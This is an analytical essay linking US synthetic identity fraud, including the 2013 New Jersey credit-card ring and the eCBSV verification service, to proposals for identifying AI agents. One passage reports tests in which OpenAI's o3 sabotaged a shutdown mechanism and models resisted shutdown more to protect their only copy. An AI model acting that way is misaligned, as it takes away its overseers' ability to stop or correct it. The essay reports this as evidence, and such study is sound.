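# What synthetic identity fraud detection teaches about verifying AI agent identities

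## How a fabricated person obtains credit

Synthetic identity fraud uses an invented person, assembled from false and sometimes real personal details, to obtain credit or benefits. It is more common in the United States than elsewhere because American institutions identify people largely by details that rarely change, above all the Social Security number. Lenders there have spent about two decades learning to detect applicants who do not exist. Their experience is now relevant to businesses that have begun to deal with AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that buy, sell and pay with little human review. An agent's identity costs almost nothing to create or copy. How much the lenders' methods can help depends on how synthetic identity fraud works and which facts about people make it detectable.

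Identity theft is a separate crime in which the thief poses as a real person and spends that person's credit, so the victim can notice and complain. A synthetic borrower does not correspond to a real person who could do this. The Federal Reserve white paper *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) is the standard public description, and it distinguishes three ways of making a synthetic identity. Fabrication uses only false details, manipulation slightly alters a real person's details until they describe somebody new, and compilation mixes real and false details. The paper's example is "Sam", a 30-year-old married copywriter with two children, whose Social Security number belongs to a five-year-old and came from a data breach. Sam's name, birth date and documents are fictitious, his address is a post office box, and the photographs on his social media accounts show other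 people or come from an image library. Specialists disagree about where the category ends, a disagreement that also appears in the loss figures below.

### The number and the file

The Social Security Administration, the federal agency that pays retirement and disability benefits, created the nine-digit Social Security number in 1936 to track workers' earnings and calculate what to pay them. Because each number is unique and generally stays with its holder for life, other agencies and private firms adopted it as a general identifier. Before opening an account, banks must collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, usually the Social Security number, according to *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

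For decades, the first three digits of a Social Security number showed where it had been issued, and the rest followed a predictable order over time, so a lender could spot a number that did not fit the applicant. In June 2011, the Social Security Administration began assigning numbers at random to protect them and extend the supply. The old check does not work on numbers issued since then, which makes it harder to tell a made-up number from a genuine one. ID Analytics, a company that sells fraud scores to lenders, estimated that nearly 40 percent of synthetic identities use a randomized number. A lender can ask the agency whether a name, number and birth date belong together, though that service also has limits.

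A credit bureau collects records of people's borrowing and sells them to lenders. Banks and other creditors, called furnishers, tell it which accounts a person holds and how promptly the person pays. The bureau has no register of births to check, so when a lender asks about someone it has no record of, it treats that person as new and opens a file. It also generally presumes that the first person to seek credit under a Social Security number is its rightful holder, and anyone who later applies with the same number has to prove otherwise.

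### From first application to bust-out

Stolen personal data is cheap. In a 2019 price list from the credit bureau Experian, reproduced by the Federal Reserve, a stolen Social Security number cost $1 and a full set of someone's personal details cost $30. If the fraudster uses a real number, it typically belongs to a child, an elderly person or a homeless person, who are unlikely to check their credit reports. The fraudster then adds a drop address, a place to receive post that does not lead back to him, such as a post office box, a vacant property or an empty holiday home. Many also forge documents and set up social media profiles.

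The invented person then applies for credit, and the lender refuses. The refusal does not set the fraudster back, because the application itself creates a credit record. When the lender sent an inquiry to a credit bureau, the bureau replied that it had no history for the applicant, then opened a file because of the inquiry. The next lender to ask will find this thin file, meaning one with little or no credit history. It shows only that another lender once asked about the name.

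The fraudster keeps applying until a lender, sometimes one that specializes in risky borrowers, approves an application. ID Analytics estimates that slightly more than half of these fraudsters apply online. Others go to a branch with false papers, because a customer who appears in person seems unlikely to have an invented identity.

After opening the first account, the fraudster builds the synthetic borrower's credit by making small purchases and paying for them on time, for months and sometimes years. The lender reports these on-time payments to the bureau, the credit score rises, and higher limits and new accounts follow. Some fraudsters shorten the wait by piggybacking, which means joining another person's well-managed account as an authorized user and inheriting part of its history. Lenders' automated marketing campaigns can also speed up the process by selecting people with high scores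 and sending pre-approved offers to synthetic borrowers among them.

The last step is the bust-out, in which the fraudster draws all available credit at once and disappears. He can sometimes use the same credit limit twice. For example, after spending the full $20,000 limit on a card, he pays the balance with a bad check. The payment posts before the check bounces, so he can spend another $20,000 and leave with $40,000 in cash or goods. He can also report that the invented cardholder has suffered identity theft, so that the bank reverses the charges and reopens the credit line.

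### The ring of 2013

In 2013 federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged eighteen people with using fabricated identities to obtain credit. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eighteen People Charged In International, $200 Million Credit Card Fraud Scam* describes three steps: "make up" an identity, "pump up" its credit, and "run up" the debts. The ring invented more than 7,000 people and obtained more than 25,000 credit cards for them. It kept more than 1,800 drop addresses, including houses, apartments and post office boxes. By the day of the arrests, investigators had confirmed more than $200 million in losses and were still counting.

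The ring also owned companies (dozens according to the prosecutors, 80 according to the Federal Reserve) that did little or no real business. It used them to obtain card terminals, where it charged its own fraudulent cards and collected the money without supplying any goods. The companies also acted as furnishers, reporting to the credit bureaus that their supposed employees and owners had long-standing accounts and had paid them off. They backdated the opening dates. The bureaus added these reports to their files, so lenders who checked an applicant's history were consulting evidence the ring had written.

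The published totals allow some simple averages.

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cards per identity | 25,000 ÷ 7,000 | about 3.6 |
| Identities per address | 7,000 ÷ 1,800 | about 3.9 |
| Cards per address | 25,000 ÷ 1,800 | about 14 |
| Identities per sham company | 7,000 ÷ 80 | about 88 |
| Loss per identity | $200 million ÷ 7,000 | about $28,600 |
| Loss per card | $200 million ÷ 25,000 | $8,000 |
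| Loss per address | $200 million ÷ 1,800 | about $111,000 |

Nearly all the inputs are minimums, so the results are rough estimates. Some experts told the Federal Reserve that the true loss was close to $1 billion. That would average $40,000 per card, which is high for cards that started with low limits, unless the ring used up the credit on many of them, restored it and used it again.

These averages are ordinary. Four people at one address looks like a family, and three or four cards is a normal number for an adult. A bank looking at a typical applicant or household in this group would have seen little to object to. The links between households were unusual, but no single lender held the records that would have shown them.

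The scheme was also laborious. Every identity needed documents, a mailing address and a run of regular payments. The Federal Reserve describes a network that grew over ten years, which averages about 700 new identities a year. The defendants spent millions of dollars on maintaining addresses and buying credit reports for the fabricated identities. That spending was small compared with the proceeds, but it tied the ring to physical places and bank accounts. Investigators traced $60 million through 169 accounts. Most of the defendants pleaded guilty after they were charged, and the government dropped the case against a few.

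### Why no victim complains

Banks usually learn of identity theft from the cardholder, who sees charges she did not make on her statement and calls. The Federal Reserve's second white paper, *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), gives this as the reason banks discover identity theft comparatively soon. A synthetic borrower's statements go to a drop address, where only the fraudster reads them. If the Social Security number belongs to a real child, the child may not learn of the credit file until applying for a first loan years later.

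The fraud models of the time did little to make up for the missing phone call. ID Analytics found that models built to catch identity theft had failed to flag 85 to 95 percent of the applicants it identified as probable synthetics. This is largely because people using synthetic accounts can be patient, whereas someone spending a real person's credit has to hurry before the victim notices. TransUnion, another large bureau, found that lenders had written off fewer than 30 percent of the likely synthetic accounts on their books, and the Federal Reserve infers that the other 70 percent were, for the time being, paying like normal customers. The miss rate calls for some caution because ID Analytics had a competing product to sell and treated its own labels as the truth, so a different definition of a synthetic identity would produce a different number. But even a much lower rate would mean that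 the older models were designed to detect the wrong behavior.

Nobody complains after the bust-out either. The collections department can't find the debtor because the debtor doesn't exist. Many lenders stop at that point, since further investigation costs money and is unlikely to recover any. A fraud loss implies that the borrower never meant to pay, but on paper a synthetic default looks like that of a real customer who meant to pay and could not, so lenders often record it as a credit loss.

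A lender that writes off the loss as bad debt, without recognizing the synthetic identity, has no reason to search for other accounts with the same number or address. After seven years the credit bureaus remove the delinquency from the file, and the fraudster can try to rebuild the same imaginary person's credit and bust out again.

### What the loss figures measure

Published estimates of the damage range from millions of dollars to tens of billions, mostly because they measure different things.

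The best-known estimate, made by the consulting firm Auriemma Group and reported by the Federal Reserve, is that synthetic identity fraud cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016. This excludes merchants' losses on store cards and auto lenders' losses. Auriemma also put the average charge-off, the debt that a lender writes off as uncollectable, at more than $15,000 per case. Dividing the $6 billion by that amount gives at most about 400,000 cases in the year. Auriemma estimated that synthetic borrowers accounted for up to a fifth of all credit losses.

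US banks must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and FinCEN's *Identity-Related Suspicious Activity* sorts the reports for 2021 by type. About 3,000 of them concerned synthetic identities, with reported amounts totaling $182 million. That total mostly reflects how often banks used the label, not how much they lost. It can include failed attempts and count the same money twice. It also omits cases that banks didn't recognize, and GAO considers it a likely underestimate because so many cases pass as credit losses. The sorting lowers the total further, because FinCEN describes bust-outs on cards opened with false information under general fraud ($149 billion) and fake Social Security numbers under false records ($45 billion).

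Data from SentiLink, a company that screens applications for lenders, support that reading. FinCEN received about 222,000 reports of identity theft, 74 for every one about a synthetic identity. Across more than 236 million applications, SentiLink's *What happened to identity fraud rates in 2H 2025* gives average rates of 5.61 percent for identity theft and 0.58 percent for synthetic fraud, a ratio of about ten to one. The two sources cover different years, and SentiLink counts applications while FinCEN counts reports, but a sevenfold discrepancy is hard to explain unless banks are filing many synthetic cases under other categories.

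The third common figure, $3.3 billion, is the amount lenders could still lose. Financial IT's *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data in Uncovering $3.3B Synthetic Identity* (2025) gives it as lenders' exposure for the year ending 2024. Exposure is the credit available to suspected synthetic identities, whether or not they ever disappear without repaying it. TransUnion calculates it with its own formula and also sells a model for detecting such identities.

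TransUnion's *H1 2026 Update* (2026), the newest edition of that series, puts exposure at $2.6 billion at the end of 2025 across auto loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans. On the same basis, exposure had risen from $2.0 billion in 2021 to $3.1 billion in 2024, so it fell by about 16 percent in 2025, the first drop in the five years shown.

By contrast, Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* relays an estimate that actual losses on unsecured credit in the United States rose from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025, or about 10 percent a year. The estimate comes from Mitek, which sells identity checks, and the advisory firm Datos Insights. The two results can both be right, since this one adds up losses over time and the other measures open credit on a single date.

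Other gaps are too wide to reconcile in that way. For 2020, Mitek and Datos count $1.8 billion in losses, while GAO notes a study, cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, that put them at $20 billion. Mitek and Datos count only unsecured credit, which explains some of the elevenfold difference but probably not most of it. The Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender* repeats industry estimates of $20 billion to $40 billion a year. Each of these totals depends on someone's rule for deciding which defaulted borrowers never existed. TransUnion's and SentiLink's series are more useful for trends because each comes from one firm that tracks the same kind of quantity from year to year.

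### Applicants made with AI

Generative AI can produce most of what the 2013 ring made by hand, including documents, photographs, employment histories and a plausible online life. Vendors and the trade press describe the effect on lending as dramatic. According to TransUnion, a fraud that once needed ten people to coordinate loan applications now needs one, using AI-generated identities and an agent that fills in the forms. Sexton (2026), in *AI is making fraud cheaper and faster*, quotes one of the company's executives as saying that AI has made the cost of entry "close to nothing". The survey numbers in that article, however, concern consumers whom scammers had contacted, so they don't measure the effect on lending. PYMNTS's *AI Fraudsters Are Building the Perfect Fake Borrower* (2026) goes further and describes borrowers whom fraudsters optimize to look statistically perfect to automated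 underwriting, the software that decides on loans. The mechanism is plausible, since a model that searches for anomalies is unlikely to flag an applicant designed to have none, but the article gives no count of such borrowers. In the Mitek and Datos research, about 40 percent of financial institutions said they were already seeing more attacks linked to AI, but that figure reflects what executives believe, and an application does not show whether AI was used to make it.

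The closest thing to a direct measurement suggests that the rate of synthetic fraud is stable. SentiLink's *What 170M+ Applications Tell Us About Fraud in 2026* (2026) covers account applications from the first half of the year. The rate fell during those six months and was lower than a year before, but it stayed within the 0.5 to 0.9 percent range that the company reports for all its earlier editions. An earlier SentiLink announcement (2025) reported a fall from 1 percent to 0.75 percent in late 2024, which starts slightly above that range, so small changes deserve little weight. Even 0.5 percent of 170 million applications is about 850,000 in half a year. The rate of identity theft, by contrast, was higher than in any previous report. Some attackers used residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from an ordinary home, and the usual detection lists did not include these proxies.

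SentiLink sells fraud detection and has no commercial reason to report a decline, which makes the finding more credible. Its one serious weakness is that the rate includes only the synthetic applicants SentiLink recognizes. If AI produces better ones, some of them will be missing from the count. The past miss rate of 85 to 95 percent shows that this can happen on a large scale.

TransUnion offers two explanations for its falling numbers. Its report suggests that fraudsters may be taking synthetic identities to less prepared fields such as education, health care and government. TransUnion's *As AI-Driven Fraud Grows More Sophisticated, Advanced Digital Defense Becomes Essential* (2026) records a 23 percent fall in the volume of suspected digital fraud in US financial services and says the general decline may reflect a shift to more profitable tactics that use AI. Either explanation may be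 true, but on this reasoning both a rise and a fall in fraud count as signs that fraudsters are using AI, and the company presents no data to distinguish the cases.

The 2026 figures do include one large increase. Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud soared 8X in 2025* reports an analysis by the data company LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which found that synthetic identity fraud grew eightfold worldwide and reached 11 percent of all reported fraud. The data come from 116 billion online transactions in sectors that include shopping, media and gambling, and LexisNexis links a strong rise in Latin America to the growth of regulated gambling there. The worldwide increase is compatible with a flat or falling rate among American borrowers. It may also support TransUnion's idea that the fraud is moving elsewhere, although LexisNexis does not track individual fraudsters across sectors. On the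 evidence so far, AI has made fake applicants cheaper to produce, but nobody has shown that it has raised their share of American credit applications.

An AI agent need not pretend to be human, but it puts a business in much the same position as the bank that received Sam's application. The agent arrives with a name and perhaps a record of good conduct, and the business has to judge whether anyone will answer for what it does, and whether a hundred agents represent a hundred customers or one. The same LexisNexis analysis found that traffic from AI agents grew by 450 percent in 2025, mainly through card payments and logins to gaming and gambling sites, though most of that traffic may be honest. Someone who wants 7,000 agents can copy a piece of software, whereas the 2013 ring needed 1,800 addresses and years of punctual payments to pass off 7,000 inventions as separate people, which left traces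 that investigators could follow.

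## What it means to identify an AI agent

Suppose a website that limits each customer to four concert tickets receives an order from an AI agent. The agent's name could refer to any of five things: the model, which is the trained network that makes the agent's decisions and may be serving thousands of other customers at once; the running instance, which is this one copy with its own instructions and history; the account or cryptographic key the agent logs in with; the operator who runs it; or the principal, which is the person or organization it acts for. A lender seldom has to make these distinctions, because the person who applies for a loan is normally the one who will owe the money.

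*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that different evidence identifies an agent's model, its deployment, its running process and whoever gave it permission to act. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can identify a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but every deployment of those weights has the same hash. The agent's configuration, which includes its standing instructions and the tools it may use, distinguishes one deployment from another, though the operator can change it at any time. Thousands of processes may share one configuration, but a short-lived certificate can show which process is running on which machine. A token, a digital pass that grants limited permission, can be traced to whoever granted it. None of this evidence establishes what the agent will do next, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

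Many organizations do not distinguish between their agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that only 21.9 percent treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 percent run them on shared keys. Outsiders then mistake several agents for one customer, which is the opposite of mistaking one party for many.

Even an agent's continuity over time can come from outside the model. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet with no built-in memory of earlier sessions. Each time the surrounding software calls the model, it supplies a document describing Ada's eleven values and manner of speaking, along with relevant records of past sessions. Nothing in the model's weights is specific to Ada, and the design would work with another company's model. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived agents, likewise notes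 that an agent can outlast a chat, a model version or the machine it runs on. Anyone who copied Ada's files could start a second Ada with the same values and session records.

### An ID for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifying each instance of an AI system, where an instance corresponds to an initial user and a history of interaction. It focuses on instances because two sessions with the same model can behave differently if their users give different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The paper compares an instance's ID to the tail number of a particular Boeing 747, which can be used to look up that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. The ID contains a unique identifier and attributes such as a description of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created that instance or that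 it created.

The identifier has two parts, one for the system and one for the instance. Unlike a register of births, the proposal needs rules for branching and merging, because software can do both.

| Event | What happens to the ID |
|---|---|
| A user opens a new chat | The instance gets a new ID |
| A user reloads a saved session | The instance keeps its old ID |
| One history splits into two branches | Each branch gets its own ID, with a link to the common ancestor |
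| Two instances merge into a third | The third gets a new ID, with links to both |
| The operator changes or retrains the model | The system part of the ID changes |

An ID is useful only if others can trust it. The paper considers three attacks: altering an ID in transit, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different instance. Existing technology, such as secure connections and digital signatures, offers defenses against all three. Whoever wrote the ID must also be trustworthy, a condition the paper sets aside. The 2013 ring shows how important this condition can be, because the credit bureaus received false reports that really did come from the ring's sham companies.

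The scheme is also easy to get around. A user can break the link between two instances by manually copying the text of one session into another, and someone who runs a model on their own computer has no hosting company to issue an ID. The paper recommended only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and said services should remain open to agents without IDs.

The following year, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) divided the work among three mechanisms in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Identity binding authenticates a person or company and links that legal identity to an agent or its actions, much as a license plate links a car to a driver. Certification provides evidence for claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. The agent ID holds and presents both the link and the evidence. The division matters because an agent is not a legal entity, so even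 a perfect record of an instance does not identify anyone to sue. The principal's name can stay private, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action.

TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, is a discouraging precedent for certification. According to the 2025 paper, it often made no checks. Research cited in the paper found that sites with the TRUSTe seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it, apparently because the seal attracted businesses that needed to look respectable.

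### Thin and thick identity

Both papers leave open how many agents there are when software splits, merges and cooperates. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) treats this as a question of legal liability. It opens with a story set in 2030, in which a homeowner accepts an AI agent's offer to speed up their internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to inspect nearby networks. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the instance that approved the change.

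The paper separates two tasks. Thin identity links each AI action to a human principal. Thick identity divides AIs into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that misbehaved. The paper argues that the law will need both. A principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and even a careful one cannot foresee or supervise everything an agent does. Since agents already change their plans when costs change, a threat to their resources could influence them directly, provided it is aimed at the right agent.

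A thought experiment about identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates the difficulty of deciding what counts as one agent. If Anna takes the blame for everything and Betty doesn't care about her, punishment never deters Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as either succeeds, they can move all their property to one and let the other confess. The law should treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second, so the boundary depends on their goals. Nobody can yet reliably read an AI's goals from its weights, and its behavior can be misleading.

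Some evidence suggests that the boundary affects behavior. In Palisade Research tests cited by Arbel and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more when the prompt described the machine as hosting their only copy. Arbel and colleagues infer that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. A reaction to one sentence in a prompt is weak support for such a broad conclusion, but it suggests that a penalty aimed at one copy may not work as intended.

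One proposed remedy is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Its owners would have to disclose their identities when they formed it. They would give a private key to an AI manager, which could issue limited tokens to other agents, for example one that allows purchases of up to $100. Businesses would check these credentials against a national registry. Any act under the A-corp's credentials would count as the company's own, and the company could not defend itself by arguing that a sub-agent had exceeded its instructions. The owners could lose their stake in the company but usually no more, although courts can already hold owners personally liable in cases such as fraud or inadequate capital.

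This arrangement provides thin identity through a chain from token to key to company to owner. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from self-interest. Because the A-corp holds the money and computing power that its AIs need, the manager has reason to share control only with agents whose goals match its own. A-corps that choose badly will run out of resources and disappear, so the survivors should behave like single agents without a regulator having to examine anyone's goals. Under the proposal, registration would eventually become compulsory for agents that take public-facing actions, on the view that market demand probably would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer prefers not to know who is behind an agent.

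The thin half of the proposal uses existing keys, registers and company law, while the thick half is a prediction about a market that does not exist. The proposal attributes goals to AIs only in the sense of behavior that tends toward a result, which is a fair reply to the objection that it treats them as though they had human desires. Synthetic identity fraud suggests a harder problem. The threat of losing its assets disciplines a company whose controllers want it to last, but a fraudster builds a good record in order to abandon it. An A-corp's controllers would profit if it borrowed heavily, moved the money elsewhere and collapsed, and recovering the loss would again depend on finding a human.

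### Provenance, accountability and uniqueness

These ideas reduce to three properties that a business such as the ticket seller can try to establish about the agents it encounters.

**Provenance** consists of verifiable facts about an agent's origin: its operator, model and software. An agent has provenance at a given time if a counterparty can check those facts without relying on the agent's own statement. Checking is easiest when a known company hosts the model. It is harder with open-weight models, because anyone can download the weights and change them outside the developer's control (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*).

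**Accountability** is a link from an agent's action to a person or organization that a court or contract can reach and that can bear the consequences. This is a stricter condition than thin identity, which would hold even if the principal had no money and was overseas.

**Uniqueness** is assurance that identities counted as separate belong to separate parties. It can't be established by examining one identity, because it depends on whether the same party controls any two identities in the group. If one party controls fifty identities, they fail this test even if each is flawless on its own.

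The controlling party here is whoever directs the agents, normally the principal. Customers who use the same hosting company to run their agents are still separate parties. Uniqueness therefore also differs from thick identity. If two strangers send copies of the same shopping agent to the same sale, they are still two customers, even if the copies' goals match closely enough to make the copies one agent in the thick sense.

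Each property can hold without the others:

- **Provenance alone.** A cloud company confirms that it runs the agent on a particular model. The customer's account belongs to a shell company with no assets, whose owner may have opened ten more.
- **Accountability alone.** An insurer guarantees any loss the agent causes but keeps its client's name and software confidential. The ticket seller will get its money, but cannot tell whether two insured agents have the same principal.
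- **Uniqueness alone.** Each agent carries an anonymous credential that a person can obtain only once and cannot transfer. The seller can count the people behind the agents without learning who they are or what software they use.

Which property matters depends on the transaction. To enforce its limit of four tickets, the seller needs uniqueness but not a name. After attending IETF 127, a meeting of engineers who write internet standards, Flanagan (2026) wrote in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that a service may need to know that an agent has permission to act without needing to know who gave it. Asking for more reduces privacy. Records that connect a person's agents across services could reveal a medical condition or a job search, including what the person wanted and would accept.

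### Four hard cases

The table assumes that all three properties hold at the start.

| Case | Provenance | Accountability | Uniqueness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator starts fifty identical copies | Survives | Survives if every copy has a link to the principal | Fails if the seller counts fifty customers |
| An agent keeps its key but changes its model | Fails until someone verifies the new model | Survives | Survives |
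| The holder of a key with a good record sells it | Fails for the operator, may survive for the model | Fails unless the link moves to the buyer or the seller stays liable | Uncertain, since the buyer may hold other keys |
| An agent delegates to sub-agents from another supplier | Survives for the agent but does not extend to the sub-agents | Survives only if the link covers every handover | Fails if the seller counts the sub-agents as separate customers |

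In the case of the fifty copies, the operator is acting for itself, so it is also the principal. Under the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues, each copy would receive its own ID. All fifty IDs would be genuine, and a ticket seller that accepted them as fifty customers would sell 200 tickets to one buyer. The 2013 ring's individual files were false, but with copied agents every record can be true even though the seller has miscounted its customers.

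Inspecting the software does not show whether fifty identical agents act for one customer or fifty, because fifty customers of a popular shopping service might each send the same agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes tying each agent to a verified principal so that others can see when several agents share one. That would show how many customers the agents act for if the principals were real and separate. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a study of agents on blockchains, treats registration as the easier half of the task and finds that no current standard guarantees that agents count as distinct entities.

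An operator may change the model behind an agent's key as an ordinary upgrade, which Ada's design allows, but the same change can conceal an attack. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an operator who registers a valid key, earns a good reputation and then secretly substitutes a malicious model. The same principal still answers for the agent, but the agent's record covers the behavior of a model that is no longer running.

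Ramil and colleagues propose registering a hash of the model and then comparing the agent's behavior with what that model should produce. They leave out trusted hardware, meaning chips that can prove which software they are running, so that the scheme works on ordinary machines. The hash therefore identifies the model that the operator declared, and a substitution can be detected only from the agent's behavior. This is difficult because a model's answers vary even without a substitution. A replacement that acted normally until the attack would go undetected until then, just as a synthetic borrower looks like a good customer until the bust-out.

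*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) computes a network's weights from the agent's private key, so that a public blockchain rejects any substitute. This closes this gap for networks made this way, but a commercial language model gets its weights from training, and nobody can compute those from a customer's key.

When someone sells an agent along with its key, the buyer can keep the same model, instructions and memory, so every technical check may give the same result as before. Even the scheme that derives the weights from the key would not detect the sale, because the buyer receives both, and the scheme assumes that the rightful owner holds the key and does not verify it. But a different person now controls the agent. If the agent's identity is still linked to the seller, a victim who follows that link will find someone who no longer runs it.

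The 2024 paper by Chan and colleagues considers the milder case of lending an ID, and suggests that fear of lasting damage to the ID's reputation may discourage this. That fear would restrain someone who wants the ID back, but not someone who has finished with it. The A-corp proposal offers a stronger deterrent. A change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, and until then the registered owner could lose their stake because of the new keyholder's actions.

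**Sub-agents from another supplier.** The agent that the ticket seller approved may pass the work to agents that have a different model and operator and that the seller has not checked. Accountability can then fail at any agent in the chain. In one scenario from the 2024 paper, a user's agent creates sub-agents through several companies and has them make scam phone calls. The phone company records each calling agent's ID, and investigators follow the ancestor links back to the user. They can't do this if the user runs the sub-agents himself or picks a supplier that issues no IDs.

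Common web credentials do not fill the gap. Chan and colleagues noted in 2025 that an OAuth token, which lets one service act for a user at another, cannot link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of delegation with more than one handover. Uniqueness is harder to judge than with fifty copies, because sub-agents from different suppliers may have nothing visible in common. Conversely, unrelated customers who hire the same supplier may look like one party.

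### Bodies, records and registers

Lending checks depend on a person having one body for life, and therefore one date of birth and one location at a time. They also depend on records about that person accumulating slowly. An adult with no records stands out, though there may be an innocent reason, and a fraudster who wants an old, well-kept file must spend years building it or find someone to falsify the dates.

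An AI agent has neither a persistent body nor a history that has to build up slowly. It can run in many places at once, and its operator can replace any part of it. If an agent with two years of good conduct is copied, the original and the copy can both truthfully present those two years, and each has an equally good claim to them. The closest equivalent in lending is piggybacking, but there the borrower uses a credit history that someone else built.

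One reply is that companies have no bodies either, yet people who do business with them can still identify them. Arbel and colleagues recall the old complaint that a corporation has "no soul to be damned, and no body to be kicked". A company can replace every employee and owner and remain the same company, because a register records its name and number and the law attaches property and debts to that entry. On this view, registration matters more than a body for identifying an agent.

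| | Person | Company | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it one thing | A living body | An entry in a register | Nothing fixed, since its weights, instructions, memory and keys can all change |
| Making another | Impossible to duplicate | An owner files papers and pays a fee | An operator copies files at almost no cost |
| History | Builds up over a lifetime | Builds up from the date of registration | May be new, long or copied from another agent |
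| Legal standing | Has rights and duties | Can own property, sue and be sued | None of its own, so a principal must answer |

The reply works for accountability, because a register can give a victim a name, an address and something to sue, whatever happens to the software. But company registration works partly because the entry names people who are responsible for the company. Before lending to a small company, a bank finds its managers in the register and contacts them to confirm who has authority. An A-corp would replace those managers with keys, which prove that the holder may act but not who the holder is.

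Registration does less to establish uniqueness, since one person can own many companies, and many US states let owners of limited liability companies keep their names off the public record. The A-corp registry would record the owners, but an agent's credentials would not normally reveal them to the other party in a sale. A ticket seller facing fifty A-corps would have to look up each one and hope that the listed owners were not stand-ins. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each company to discourage people from forming many of them. Similar costs did not stop the 2013 ring from running dozens of sham companies.

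## Checking an identity with the body that issued it

Since 2020, American lenders have been able to check electronically with the Social Security Administration whether a name, Social Security number and date of birth belong together. They do this through a service called electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV). Several groups are building registers of AI agents that websites could consult in a similar way. The lenders' experience suggests what such a register can establish, what it costs to run and how often its customers will use it.

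### Why lenders have to ask

Random assignment of Social Security numbers ended lenders' old check against the Social Security Administration's High Group List. For each combination of first three digits, the list showed how far the agency had worked through the fourth and fifth digits, so a lender could tell that a number beyond that point had not been issued yet. The agency froze the list when random assignment began on June 25, 2011, according to its *What is Social Security Number (SSN) Randomization?*.

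Under the remaining format rules, no valid Social Security number starts with 000, 666 or anything from 900 to 999, has 00 as its fourth and fifth digits, or ends in 0000. Those rules still allow about 889 million of the billion possible combinations, so a fraudster who types nine digits at random will pass a format check about 89 percent of the time.

The frozen list has one remaining use. If it shows that a number did not exist in June 2011, the number looks odd on an application from a 40-year-old who claims to have grown up in Ohio. There can be an innocent explanation, though, because immigrants often receive their numbers as adults. The first people born under random assignment turn 18 in June 2029, and from then on the list will become less and less useful for checking young applicants.

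The Federal Reserve describes credit repair firms that sell "credit privacy numbers" to people with bad credit, to use in place of their Social Security numbers. Some of these are valid numbers that the Social Security Administration has not yet assigned. They are correctly formatted, so only the agency can tell that they belong to nobody.

### How the check works

The Social Security Administration's *User Agreement*, which every direct customer of eCBSV must sign, sets out the procedure:

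1. **Consent.** The applicant signs a statement, on paper or electronically, that lets the agency disclose the result to a named lender for a stated purpose. The consent lasts 90 days unless it gives another date. The lender keeps it for auditors to inspect and does not send it to the agency.
2. **Submission.** The lender, or a company working for it, sends the applicant's full name, Social Security number and complete date of birth.
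3. **Comparison.** The agency's computers compare the three items with its master file of number holders. They allow for some common typing errors.
4. **Answer.** The lender receives a "yes" or a "no". A "no" now identifies which item failed to match, and either answer includes a warning if the agency's records show that the holder has died.

Sam, the Federal Reserve's fictitious copywriter, would fail this check because his number belongs to a child with a different name and date of birth. An invented number would fail too, unless it happened to belong to someone with the same name and date of birth. A manipulated identity has a better chance of passing, because a small change to a real person's name might fall within the tolerance for typing errors. The agency does not publish how wide that tolerance is.

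A fraudster cannot build up a record at the Social Security Administration as he can at a credit bureau. Repeated inquiries about Sam add nothing to the agency's master file, and lenders cannot write to that file.

### The audit of 2024

Congress ordered the service in 2018 and required its users to pay the full cost. When GAO audited it in 2024, the agency running it had spent about $62 million and recovered about $25 million. The original forecast was that 123 direct customers would make 1.1 billion checks in fiscal 2021. In fiscal 2023, customers made 76.8 million checks, about 7 percent of that forecast.

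The agency raised its fees because of the shortfall. Annual fees ranged from $400 to $860,000 in December 2019 and from $7,000 to $8.25 million by July 2023. For a customer that bought 7 million checks a year, the bill rose from $276,500 to $4.5 million. Some customers then bought fewer checks or left, and over the following months the agency collected $471,000 less than a year earlier. One customer avoided the increase by canceling its subscription and taking out a new one through a separate legal entity before the higher price took effect.

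GAO also interviewed 16 companies, of which six were direct customers, five used the service through an intermediary and five did not use it. GAO chose them for variety, so their answers show what kinds of problems users had but not how common those problems were across the industry. Most called the service valuable because its records are authoritative. The companies had three kinds of complaints.

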